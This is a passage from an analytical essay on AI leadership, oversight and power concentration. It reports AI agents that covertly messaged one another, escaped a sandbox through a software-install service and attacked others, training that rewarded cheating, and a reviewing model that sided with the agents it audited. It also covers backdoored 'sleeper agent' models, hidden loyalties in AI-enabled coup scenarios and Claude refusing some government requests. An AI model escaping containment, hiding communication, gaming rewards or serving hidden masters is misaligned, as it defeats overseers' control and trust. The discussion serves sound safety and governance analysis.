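A leading developer may meet a new kind of failure before anyone knows how to recognise it. OpenAI describes the July attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation. Weeks earlier, its staff had seen agents leaving messages for one another, but they had no previous case from which to learn what this could lead to. Anthropic had OpenAI's case to learn from, and it found its own incidents within about a day of starting to look. A leader's mistakes can therefore make followers safer, provided the leader publishes them.

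The top-ranked company is not always the first to have a problem. Anthropic's incidents began in April, before OpenAI's agents had left their first message. OpenAI describes the model behind most of the July attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to the public the same month, so that model was not far ahead of the public frontier. Greenblatt estimates that Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Nobody has published how many agents of each model took part in the test, so readers cannot calculate which model was more likely to misbehave. But leaders test many models that they never release, and any of these could have faults that the public versions lack.

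Leaders also hand more of their research to AI. At Anthropic, Claude leads 26% of it. If an AI system writes the software that trains and monitors its successor, its mistakes can end up in the next model, and the staff know less about how that software works. Fast research also makes it more harmful to discover a problem late. At OpenAI, agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and the main shutdown came 58 days later, on 23 July. In 58 days, a developer working at ten times the ordinary speed would make about 19 months of ordinary progress.

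People may need AI to find out what AI has done. METR and Redwood could not read all of their roughly 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, using about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. Sol had taken part in the attack. It made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had lied.

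### Using the best models for safety research

The same investigation also shows an advantage of leading. METR writes that examining so much material in the time available would have been completely infeasible without AI. A leading developer can use its best models, including ones nobody else has, to search for faults in its systems and develop remedies. OpenAI has done this with millions of records from past training and tests.

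In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude, working as an alignment researcher, developed training methods to correct alignment failures in a model. Anthropic measured the model's behaviour in part with Petri, an automated tool that tests for misconduct by putting a model in difficult situations. Anthropic rejected any method that made the model worse at one or more of a limited set of skills chosen in advance. It called the findings encouraging and plans to study the approach on models closer to those it sells.

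It also listed several limits:

- The failures were narrower than those that occur in real use. They did not include political bias, for example.
- Some failures are so rare or so new that no test for them exists.
- A method that passed could still have damaged skills that Anthropic did not measure.
- Good results on Petri do not guarantee good behaviour in the real world.
- Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

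The last of these could be the most important, because OpenAI's research model learned to cheat more during reinforcement learning. A correction that wore off during that training would be of little use.

Automated research makes a leader safer only if it speeds up safety work at least as much as everything else. Capability research has an advantage because its results are easier to check automatically than a model's behaviour in a situation nobody has thought of. Anthropic later assessed that monitoring models and reducing reward hacking get harder as models advance.

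The leader also shares part of its advantage in safety research with outsiders, who can rent its released models and apply its published methods. They lack access to its unreleased models and to the training records that show how a fault arose. Evaluators embedded with the leader could get some of that access. The leader would still have to devote enough of its compute and staff to safety to benefit from its position.

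### Can anyone control superintelligence?

Some people think that all this work will fail in the end. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that superintelligence of the kind companies are pursuing would be "inherently uncontrollable". Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Developers train AI systems to reach goals without telling them how, and nobody can read the weights well enough to predict what a system will do.
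2. A superintelligence would combine a high degree of autonomy, wide-ranging abilities and more than human intelligence, and might work hundreds of times faster than people.
3. People cannot control something that they can neither understand nor predict.
4. Power would therefore pass to the system, whoever had built it.

The argument applies to governments as much as to companies. If the argument is correct, it makes no difference whether the United States or China builds superintelligence first, or whether a careful developer beats a careless one. Aguirre thinks that competitors pursue superintelligence because they expect it to give them power, but that it would absorb their power instead.

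Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, an agent that worked 100 times as fast as a person could do 50 hours of human work before staff had to act. A thousand such agents could do 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of one person's full-time work. OpenAI wants to develop automatic shutdowns for severe cases, which would remove this delay but make people depend on another automated system.

The third step is the easiest to dispute. Nobody can predict every move of a good chess program, but its owner can always switch it off, because it can do nothing except play chess. People control it by limiting what it can do, without having to understand it. Aguirre accepts this and proposes building "Tool AI", which would never combine all three properties in the second step. A system could be highly capable but narrow, or wide-ranging but dependent on constant human supervision. He would enforce this limit with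 legal caps on the compute used to train and run AI, backed by security features in the chips.

He also writes that humanity might later choose to build more independent systems, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely. His claim is therefore mainly about superintelligence built with present methods and under present pressures, which puts him closer to his opponents than the word "inherently" suggests. Amodei also fears that AI which builds its own successors could advance faster than people can control it, which is one reason he calls for slowing down, and OpenAI has proposed its own limits on superintelligence. All three think that control depends on how people build AI and how quickly, but they disagree about how much people need to understand before going further.

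Aguirre notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all signed a statement that AI poses a risk of extinction. But someone can believe this without believing that control is impossible, and all three still run companies building more capable AI.

The July attack gives some support to both sides. OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating, and the same models behaved far better with ordinary safeguards, so how a developer builds and runs a system matters. But the sandbox was the sort of limit Tool AI would depend on, and the agents got out of it through a service that OpenAI had given them for installing software. These agents were well below superintelligence. A much more capable system would be much better at searching for a way around a limit, and a developer could not be sure that the limit would hold until the system had tried to get past it.

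## Who inside a leading company or country would hold the power?

Even if a developer keeps control of its AI, some person or group must still decide how to use it. "The United States leads" could mean that the president, the defence secretary, the head of a private company, or a few engineers who can change how the model behaves decide how to use the most capable system. "OpenAI leads" is almost as vague, because its executives, directors, staff and suppliers can want different things.

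With most technologies, leaders need many people to carry out their plans, and those people can refuse. Very capable AI could do that work instead.

### Why rulers need other people

In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared a new government. Civil servants would not carry out its orders, workers went on strike, and the coup's leaders gave up within days. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed.

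Suppose a plan to seize power needs *k* people, and each has a probability *q* of refusing or exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that everybody goes along is

(1 − *q*)^*k*

With *q* at 5%, the chance that nobody will stop a plan is 0.6% if it needs 100 people and 60% if it needs ten. Real people do not decide independently, since plotters choose loyal helpers and many soldiers wait to see who is winning. But when a plan needs fewer people, fewer still have the chance to stop it.

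AI that could run ministries, watch the population and operate weapons would make *k* much smaller. A government that got most of its income from automated companies would also have less to fear from a strike.

### How AI could help someone seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy. They describe three ways to do it:

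1. **Open loyalty.** A head of state or military commander replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that person.
2. **Hidden loyalty.** Someone who builds an AI system secretly makes it loyal to them. The system passes its security tests, the government installs it in the armed forces, and it later acts for its secret master.
3. **Exclusive access.** A few people keep an AI for themselves that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy or designing weapons, and use it to gain power until they can take over.

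Open loyalty is mainly useful to people who already hold high office, because they can present each replacement as ordinary modernisation. Hidden loyalty is useful to people with access to training. Exclusive access depends most directly on a lead. A developer's executives can have it whenever they internally use a model that nobody else has.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested part of the idea of hidden loyalty by training models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer can hide a simple trigger in a model, but not that anyone can make a model serve one person's interests over years of varied work.

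To prevent such takeovers, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to forbid their AI from helping with coups, have models audited for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. They want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, supervise frontier developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

These rules have to bind the people at the top, who may be able to change them. A chief executive who can order staff to train a model without a restriction is not really subject to that restriction. Developers also have legitimate reasons to run models without safeguards, as OpenAI did in its July test, so copies that would help with almost anything already exist inside companies. Requiring several people to approve the use of such a copy and letting outsiders inspect the records would replace part of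 the protection that a large staff now provides.

The AI of 2026 cannot replace an army or a civil service. Exclusive access could become dangerous sooner than the other two, because hacking and persuasion do not require robots.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board tried to overrule the company's chief executive in November 2023. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business, so its directors did not answer to investors. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

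More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it had invested about $13 billion, supplied OpenAI's computers and had the right to use its models, so it could have given the staff most of what they needed to continue their work. Altman returned within five days, and three of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

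The staff were not impartial, because a collapse would have cost them a great deal of money. OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

An outside law firm's review, which OpenAI summarized publicly in March 2024, found that the directors had been entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it. It also found that they had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The episode therefore does not show how staff would react if a board stopped a dangerous project, but it suggests that a board's legal authority may have little effect if the staff and the main supplier both reject its decision.

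Staff had this power because OpenAI could not build models without them. As AI does more of the research by itself, threats to resign will matter less, whether employees are trying to protect a chief executive or stop one.

OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the new public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The foundation initially owned about 26% of the company, and Microsoft about 27%. A safety committee under the foundation can stop the release of a model.

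Delaware's attorney general attached conditions to the change. When OpenAI's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI also had a year to ensure that at least two of the foundation's directors, including the safety committee's chair, did not sit on the company's board. The other directors can still serve on both boards, so the foundation's directors mostly supervise themselves.

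### Founders, trustees and shareholders at Anthropic

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company needs before selling shares to the American public. By the time it listed in November, it had five classes of shares. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describe how the votes work.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
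|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | 49.9% of votes on general matters |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | No general votes |

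Anthropic's seven founders decide together how to vote their Class F share, with one vote each. If a simple majority of them is enough, four founders control 50.1% of the general vote. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares, so all seven have about 61% when the Class F share is included. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the Class F share keeps its voting power however much of the company the founders own, and Anthropic knows of no direct precedent for this structure among public companies.

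The trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. They cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves, but they can replace most of the directors, who could then dismiss him. On paper, that gives outsiders a strong check on him.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's founders can overrule the company's trust if the employees support them, and that the trust will run Anthropic only after enough founders have left. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign before the board gave way, but Anthropic's founders and employees could apparently get a similar result under the company's own rules.

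So the trust protects better against one founder who has lost the others' confidence than against all seven acting together. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Its trustees might remove a dishonest executive but hesitate to challenge a technical decision about whether a model is safe.

Public investors have less influence than the founders or the trust. They can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money, but they cannot outvote the founders. This makes it easier for Anthropic to give up profit for safety, but harder for outsiders to correct the founders if they misuse their position.

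### What suppliers can do

Some of Anthropic's suppliers are now also its shareholders. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that Google, Microsoft and the chip designer AMD took part in a private sale of shares alongside the listing, and that Nvidia was to buy $10 billion of stock. Nvidia's stake would be less than 1% of the company at its valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so owning shares would give Nvidia little power.

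Supplying compute gives these companies more power. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it loans to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of its shares. A supplier that delayed chips or refused a loan could slow Anthropic's research without casting a shareholder vote.

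But the suppliers also need Anthropic's payments, and Anthropic has several suppliers, so any one of them would find it hard to dictate how Anthropic uses its models. They could exert much more control if they acted together, or if the government told them to stop supplying it.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. This refusal matters for the risk of a coup because both uses are among those that would most reduce a government's need for people to cooperate.

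Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in late February 2026 that his department would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He made the formal determination four days later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The department can now remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. An appeals court upheld these powers, but under its ruling other parts of the government can still use Anthropic's products.

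Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, which applied different laws. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that one law deals mainly with malicious acts by adversaries. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the Pentagon had used this law unlawfully. She found that the Pentagon's actions "were based on a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

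The other law covers "any person" who could disrupt or manipulate a system, whatever their motive. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision under this law, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security work. The majority did not doubt that Anthropic meant well but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treated a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions as this kind of risk.

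The Pentagon raised a serious concern that commanders could not be sure Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. According to PJ Media, Claude had refused some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. Officials did not accuse Anthropic of secretly sabotaging Claude. But if a private company can change what a military system will do, it has some power over the armed forces, although nobody elected it. The problem would be far worse if the system had hidden loyalties.

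Seventeen former national security officials replied in a court filing that a company cannot promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can get it blacklisted. They also argued that the Department of Defense made its decision before it came up with reasons, and warned that other developers may drop restrictions to avoid the same treatment as Anthropic.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse expects it to rehear this one (*The D.C.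 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

So far, the Pentagon has not been able to get Claude without the two restrictions, and Anthropic has not been able to keep its place in the Pentagon's systems. But the department can buy from other developers, so Anthropic's refusal limits only what the government does with Claude. Buying from several suppliers makes it harder for one developer to gain secret control of the armed forces, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want. But it also lets a government choose the supplier that objects least to how its AI is used.

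### Governments as owners

A government can also gain influence by buying part of a company. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on the board. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed firm bought only 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary but got the right to appoint one of its three directors. The rights attached to a stake can therefore matter far more than its size, as they do at Anthropic.

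State ownership does not determine who in the government makes the decisions. An elected parliament, a president and an intelligence agency could use the same shares very differently. In China, Xi Jinping has gathered so much power that state control may come close to control by one man.

### One national project or several companies?

Some people want the United States and its allies to combine their frontier AI developers into a single project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, the research institute that also published "AI-Enabled Coups", concludes that centralising development would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain.

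Security is the best argument for a single project. A thief who wants the weights of a frontier model needs to break into only one developer. If each of *n* developers has an independent probability *p* of losing its weights, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each developer carries a 10% risk, the combined risk is 27% with three developers and 41% with five. A single project would therefore be safer even if its own risk were twice that of an ordinary company. It could also use the government's best security.

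A single project might attract earlier and more serious attacks, though. The government could instead require strong security from several companies, which would have a large financial incentive to comply. If three companies each reduced their risk from 10% to 3%, the combined risk would fall to about 9%. A single project still looks somewhat better on security, but much of its advantage comes from standards that several companies could also meet.

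It is harder to judge how a single project would affect racing. The project would have no domestic rivals, and its combined chips might give it a longer lead over China, with more time to slow down later. This is a strong argument for a single project if American companies take risks mainly because they are competing closely with each other.

But China might respond by combining its own developers. Pausing might also be politically difficult for a project that existed to beat China, even with a comfortable lead. Several companies can compete over safety as well as speed, and a government can restrain them with common rules. Forethought thinks it is unclear which arrangement would lead to less racing with China.

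Having several leading companies protects against the abuse of power better than having one. OpenAI also argues this, writing that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power" and rejecting a race that one company wins. This view suits OpenAI, which wants to keep competing, but there is a good reason for it. A developer with close rivals has to sell its best models to keep its customers, so other people get powerful AI too. A monopoly could keep the best systems for itself and the government.

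Supporters of a single project can reply that its founders could build protections into it. For example, the project could let many companies sell access to its models, or a law could stop it from lobbying politicians. Forethought answers that these protections would depend on policy, whereas a company with competitors sells access because it needs to survive. A project that became powerful enough might ignore its own rules.

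Outside scrutiny is also a reason to prefer several companies to a single project, though a less clear one. A competitor has experts who understand the technology and a reason to expose a rival's failures. Amazon, for example, found the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, although the government's drastic response shows that a rival's report can do more harm than the fault. A single secret project would leave few independent experts to examine it. On the other hand, inspectors could watch one project more easily than five, and Congress could give them access to everything.

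Several companies under strict common security rules seem better than a single project, mainly because a government could merge the companies later but might be unable to break up one project that had become very powerful. Someone who thinks stolen weights or loss of control are much more likely than a coup could reasonably disagree.

This protection lasts only while the companies stay close in ability. In 2026 American developers usually matched each other's new abilities within four months, which limited how long any one of them could have exclusive access. Being this close also pressures them to neglect safety. If one company pulled far ahead, its executives would have much of the power of a national project without the public mandate.

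### Would a democracy's lead be safer?

Supporters of an American lead argue that the US constitution divides power among the president, Congress and the courts, while China and Russia each concentrate it in one person. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world under American leadership would be preferable if the United States kept this division of power, but they doubt that the division would survive a successful race to superintelligence.

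The Manhattan Trap argues that the winner of an AI race could also overpower opponents at home, so democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of the few people controlling the AI. The paper says such an AI would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, just as a good soldier refuses an illegal order. Working out those principles requires time and political debate, and a secret race allows little of either.

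Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the danger depends on how fast AI improves and how concentrated that improvement is. After a very fast intelligence explosion, the first project could decide whether to give power back to elected leaders or anyone else. If progress were slower and spread among many developers, no single project would have that choice.

Democratic institutions restrained the government to some extent in 2026. Anthropic sued the Pentagon, a judge ruled for it, and former officials criticised the administration openly. All of this would be much less likely in China. But the appeals court ruled almost seven months after the formal determination, about as long as the average American lead over China. Judges can issue temporary orders much sooner, but these work only if officials obey them.

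A democracy therefore has an advantage over a dictatorship, because it starts with more people who can say no. It loses that advantage if it automates their jobs without replacing the check they provide. The understanding on military AI that Bessent reported from Shenzhen would not prevent this, because a single loyal officer could satisfy its requirement for human involvement.

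## Would a lead in neurotechnology matter?

Some people hope to keep humans in charge of AI by improving the human brain or copying it. Elon Musk founded Neuralink, the brain-implant company, in 2016. Vance reports in *The Merge*, a magazine feature on the company's first patient, that Musk thinks humans and machines will become one. If Musk is right, a company or country might shape advanced intelligence through a lead in neurotechnology, meaning technology that records, alters or reproduces the working of a nervous system.

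Three kinds of neurotechnology could have this effect:

- A brain-computer interface (BCI) carries signals between a living brain and a machine.
- Whole brain emulation would run a detailed model of one particular brain on a computer.
- Brain-inspired AI borrows principles that scientists have found in brains, without copying anyone's brain. Bostrom calls it neuromorphic AI.

Interfaces and brain-inspired AI already exist. Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's.

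### Brain implants in 2026

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 thin threads, which a surgical robot inserts into the part of the brain that controls the hands and arms. Software learns which patterns of brain activity go with which intended movements and turns the patterns into commands for a computer. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a French summary of the company's own publications, lists 21 participants and trials in four countries as of 28 January 2026. Some participants type up to 40 words a minute by imagining moving their fingers. In July, Neuralink showed a participant steering an electric wheelchair, according to 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026). The company reports no serious harm from the device, which no regulator has yet approved.

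China's medical regulator approved a simpler implant, NEO, on 13 March 2026. Surgeons place the coin-sized device outside the dura mater, the membrane around the brain, so it does not touch brain tissue. When the patient tries to grasp something, the system decodes the signal and an air-powered glove closes the hand (People's Daily Online, *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use*). The first commercial patient received the implant in Shanghai on 13 July, according to *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (王, 2026). American regulators had cleared a brain-surface array from Precision Neuroscience in 2025, but only for up to 30 days' use.

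| | Neuralink (US) | Neuracle's NEO (China) |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Inside the brain's outer layer | Outside the dura mater |
| Electrodes | 1,024 | 8 |
| People | 21 by January 2026 | 36 in tests before approval |
| Users control | Computers, phones, a robotic arm, a wheelchair | A glove |
| Approved for sale | Nowhere | In China |

China is ahead in approving brain implants, but the United States is ahead in what they can do. China's NEO implant is only for people who can still partly move their upper arms. This is partly because it has fewer channels and sits further from the neurons, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Greek news site Liberal.

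The American lead is hard to express in months. A Chinese team first put a device broadly similar to Neuralink's into a person in March 2025, 14 months after Neuralink did. But American researchers implanted electrodes in a paralysed man's brain in 2004, so one could also say the lead is two decades.

### National plans

China's latest five-year plan lists BCIs among six industries of the future. In 2026, BCIs appeared in the government's annual work report for the first time, according to ECNS's *China approves world's first invasive BCI medical device* (2026). In 2025, seven government bodies set a target of two or three globally influential BCI companies by 2030. The state has promised faster reviews and early guidance on who will pay for the devices.

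The regulator has started to carry this out. It published rules for classifying BCIs in June 2026, and in July it put a more ambitious implant from the company NeuroXess on a fast track (Qi, 2026, *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*). In September it approved a technical standard, effective September 2027, for the data that AI-based BCIs use (Du and Li, 2026, *China releases world’s first AI-enabled brain-computer interface medical device standard*). Foreign companies that want to sell in China may have to follow such standards, so China could influence the technology without having the most capable implant.

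American public money for neurotechnology goes mainly to research. The largest programme, the BRAIN Initiative, began in 2013. Its budget fell from $680 million in fiscal 2023 to $321 million in 2025. The Transmitter's *The State of Neuroscience* (2025) warns that policy changes and cuts threaten a wide range of American research and training programmes. Neuralink alone raised $650 million from investors in 2025, about twice the BRAIN Initiative's budget that year. The American lead in implants therefore depends heavily on a few private companies.

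### Could implants produce better overseers?

People might supervise AI more effectively if they could exchange thoughts directly with a computer, but so far implants have only restored abilities that patients had lost. An able-bodied person using an ordinary mouse sends a computer about 8 to 10 bits per second. Several Neuralink participants have reached that range, and one passed 10 bits per second in his first week. That is a great improvement for someone who cannot move their hands, but a healthy person would gain almost nothing over using a mouse.

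Sending information to the brain faster may not help much. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that the eyes already carry about 10 million bits per second into the brain, and the hard part is making sense of them. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the week they attacked Hugging Face. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 194 hours to look at them all, which is longer than the 168 hours in a week. An implant would have to speed up thinking itself, and nobody has shown that an implant can do this.

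Bostrom wants more capable people to oversee the arrival of superintelligence. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he suggests getting them through genetic engineering and better institutions. He admits that smarter people would also build superintelligence sooner, but thinks this would be worth it. Genetically enhanced children would take about 20 years to grow up, far longer than most AI developers expect to wait for superintelligence.

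Implants also spread slowly. The number of Neuralink participants rose from three in 2024 to 21 in January 2026. Even if it grew sevenfold every year, reaching a million people would take another five and a half years. Musk wrote that Neuralink would begin high-volume production and almost entirely automated surgery in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. Each new user would still need a brain operation.

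### Surveillance and coercion

Scientists can already decode some thoughts in the laboratory. In 2023, researchers at the University of Texas used a brain scanner to reconstruct the gist of stories that volunteers heard or imagined. Each decoder needed about 16 hours of scans from a volunteer, worked only on that person, and failed if they deliberately thought about something else. In 2025, a Stanford-led team decoded sentences that people with implants only imagined saying. The team also showed how to protect users' privacy by having the decoder start only when the user thought of a particular phrase.

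Covert mind-reading at a distance remains conjecture, but a government or employer can put people under pressure without it. In 2019, pupils at a Chinese primary school wore headbands that supposedly measured their attention, until parents complained and the authorities stopped it. The headbands came from a company founded in Massachusetts. The school did not need a lead in neurotechnology because it had a supplier and the authority to make children wear the product.

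A government can use this kind of power mostly within its own country, because it cannot easily make a rival's officials wear its devices. The US government has still treated neurotechnology as a security issue. In 2021 the Commerce Department asked for advice on controlling BCI exports. It also restricted sales to Chinese military medical institutes, citing work on "purported brain-control weaponry", although there is no public evidence that such weapons work.

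### How close is whole brain emulation?

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory not in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would reproduce the brain's internal processes, so it would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

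To build one, researchers would have to record the brain's activity, map its wiring, and run a model that fits both. They make the map by cutting a dead brain into extremely thin slices and photographing them under a microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

| Brain | Neurons | Progress on the wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a tiny worm | 302 | Complete since 1986 |
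| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Imaged and traced; corrections under way |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete since 2024 |
| Mouse | 70 million | About one cubic millimetre, or 0.2% |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, or less than a millionth |

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the largest brain that scientists have completely mapped. The cost of mapping has dropped from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm to roughly $100 for the zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites an estimate for the mouse from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, of $7 billion to $21 billion for corrections by people, plus a few hundred million dollars for images. The $7 billion figure matches the low end of that estimate. Better AI could make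 the corrections far cheaper.

Recording a brain's activity may be harder than mapping it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see every signal. A wiring map also does not show how strong each connection is or how it changes when the animal learns. The most advanced model of a whole animal, a simulated worm from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, can wriggle forward but cannot learn.

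China is strong in large simulations too. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, taking about two minutes for each simulated second. The simulation didn't reproduce any particular person's brain, because nobody has a wiring map of a human brain. American institutions have led much of the work on mapping brains, including the fly brain. Each country leads in part of the work, and neither is close to emulating a human brain.

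Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls it increasingly plausible that faithful models of brains with under a million neurons could be built within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. A human emulation is probably a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

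### Would emulations arrive in time?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that emulations will almost certainly come after AGI. It estimates that even with superintelligent help, the first human emulation would take at least six months and more likely over a year, because the work would include growing neurons for experiments, testing the method on mice and then scanning a human brain. American AI companies usually catch up with each other in four months, so a company that used its AI lead to start work on emulation could lose that lead before it finished.

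The first emulations would also be expensive. The essay's central estimate is 20,000 H100-class chips for each one, at $2 per chip per hour. If the emulation ran at *v* times human speed, an hour of its work would cost

20,000 × $2 / *v*

At ordinary speed, that is $40,000. At five times human speed, about the fastest the author thinks possible with current connections between chips, it is $8,000, or 40 times the price of a highly paid expert. AI would cost even less than the expert. The author wrote the essay with help from Claude and calls the calculations rough, but emulations could compete with AI on price only if the estimates were wrong by a very large factor.

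Emulations might therefore matter only if the world stopped or greatly slowed AI development and used the time to build them. The author puts the chance that such a halt happens and emulations prove useful at about 1%. In that case, a lead in emulation could suddenly become very valuable.

### Bostrom on promoting emulation

Bostrom considers whether it would be safer to have emulations before other kinds of machine intelligence. An emulation would start with human motives, and people would understand its abilities better than those of an unfamiliar AI. Emulations could also help people prepare for more powerful AI.

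But emulation would not remove the danger from AI, because somebody would still build AI later. The world would have to survive two transitions instead of one. Suppose AI carries a risk *a* of catastrophe if it comes first. If emulations come first, they carry a risk *e*, and the later arrival of AI carries a risk *b*. Having emulations first is safer if

1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *b*) < *a*

For example, if *a* = 20%, *e* = 5% and *b* = 10%, the total risk with emulations first is 14.5%, so they are worth having. If emulations helped less and *b* were 16%, the total would be just over 20%, and they would not be worth having.

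Bostrom also worries that attempting emulation may produce brain-inspired AI instead, because researchers who were partway to an emulation would probably learn enough about the brain to build that first. He considers brain-inspired AI the most dangerous kind, because its makers could get it to work without understanding it well, and it would not have an actual person's values. In the first example above, if brain-inspired AI had a 30% risk, promoting emulation would be a mistake when the chance of getting brain-inspired AI instead was more than about 35%.

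*Superintelligence 27*, from Katja Grace's reading group on Bostrom's book, says that promoting emulation makes sense if one is pessimistic that people can solve the problem of controlling AI, and if brain-inspired AI and the second transition seem less worrying. Grace also doubts that emulations would arrive gradually (*Superintelligence 27*). An unfinished emulation might be useless and a finished one able to do a person's job, so the change could be abrupt.

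*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) is more favourable to emulation. Eth thinks that emulations of intelligent and ethical people would be the best possible team to build AI safely, especially if they thought much faster than we do. He also argues that creating an emulation requires tiny probes that can observe living connections between neurons. Promoting these probes would help emulation more than it would help brain-inspired AI, and so could avoid some of the danger that Bostrom describes.

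Eth and the LessWrong essay disagree most clearly about whether an emulation would tolerate small errors. Eth expects it to, because the brain does. The essay agrees for thinking over a few seconds, but not for learning and personality, which drugs, lack of sleep and tiny genetic differences can alter. A slightly wrong model might therefore produce someone who is "effectively drunk or insane". Until researchers have an emulated animal that learns normally for weeks, there is little evidence that copied people would be trustworthy overseers.

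Bostrom also thought that emulations would extend the frontrunner's lead, perhaps enough for it to develop AI with little interference from others. That could give the frontrunner more time to work on safety. Emulations could also make it easier to seize power, because a ruler who needed 1,000 loyal helpers could copy one loyal person 1,000 times.

### Stolen computers and the order of discoveries

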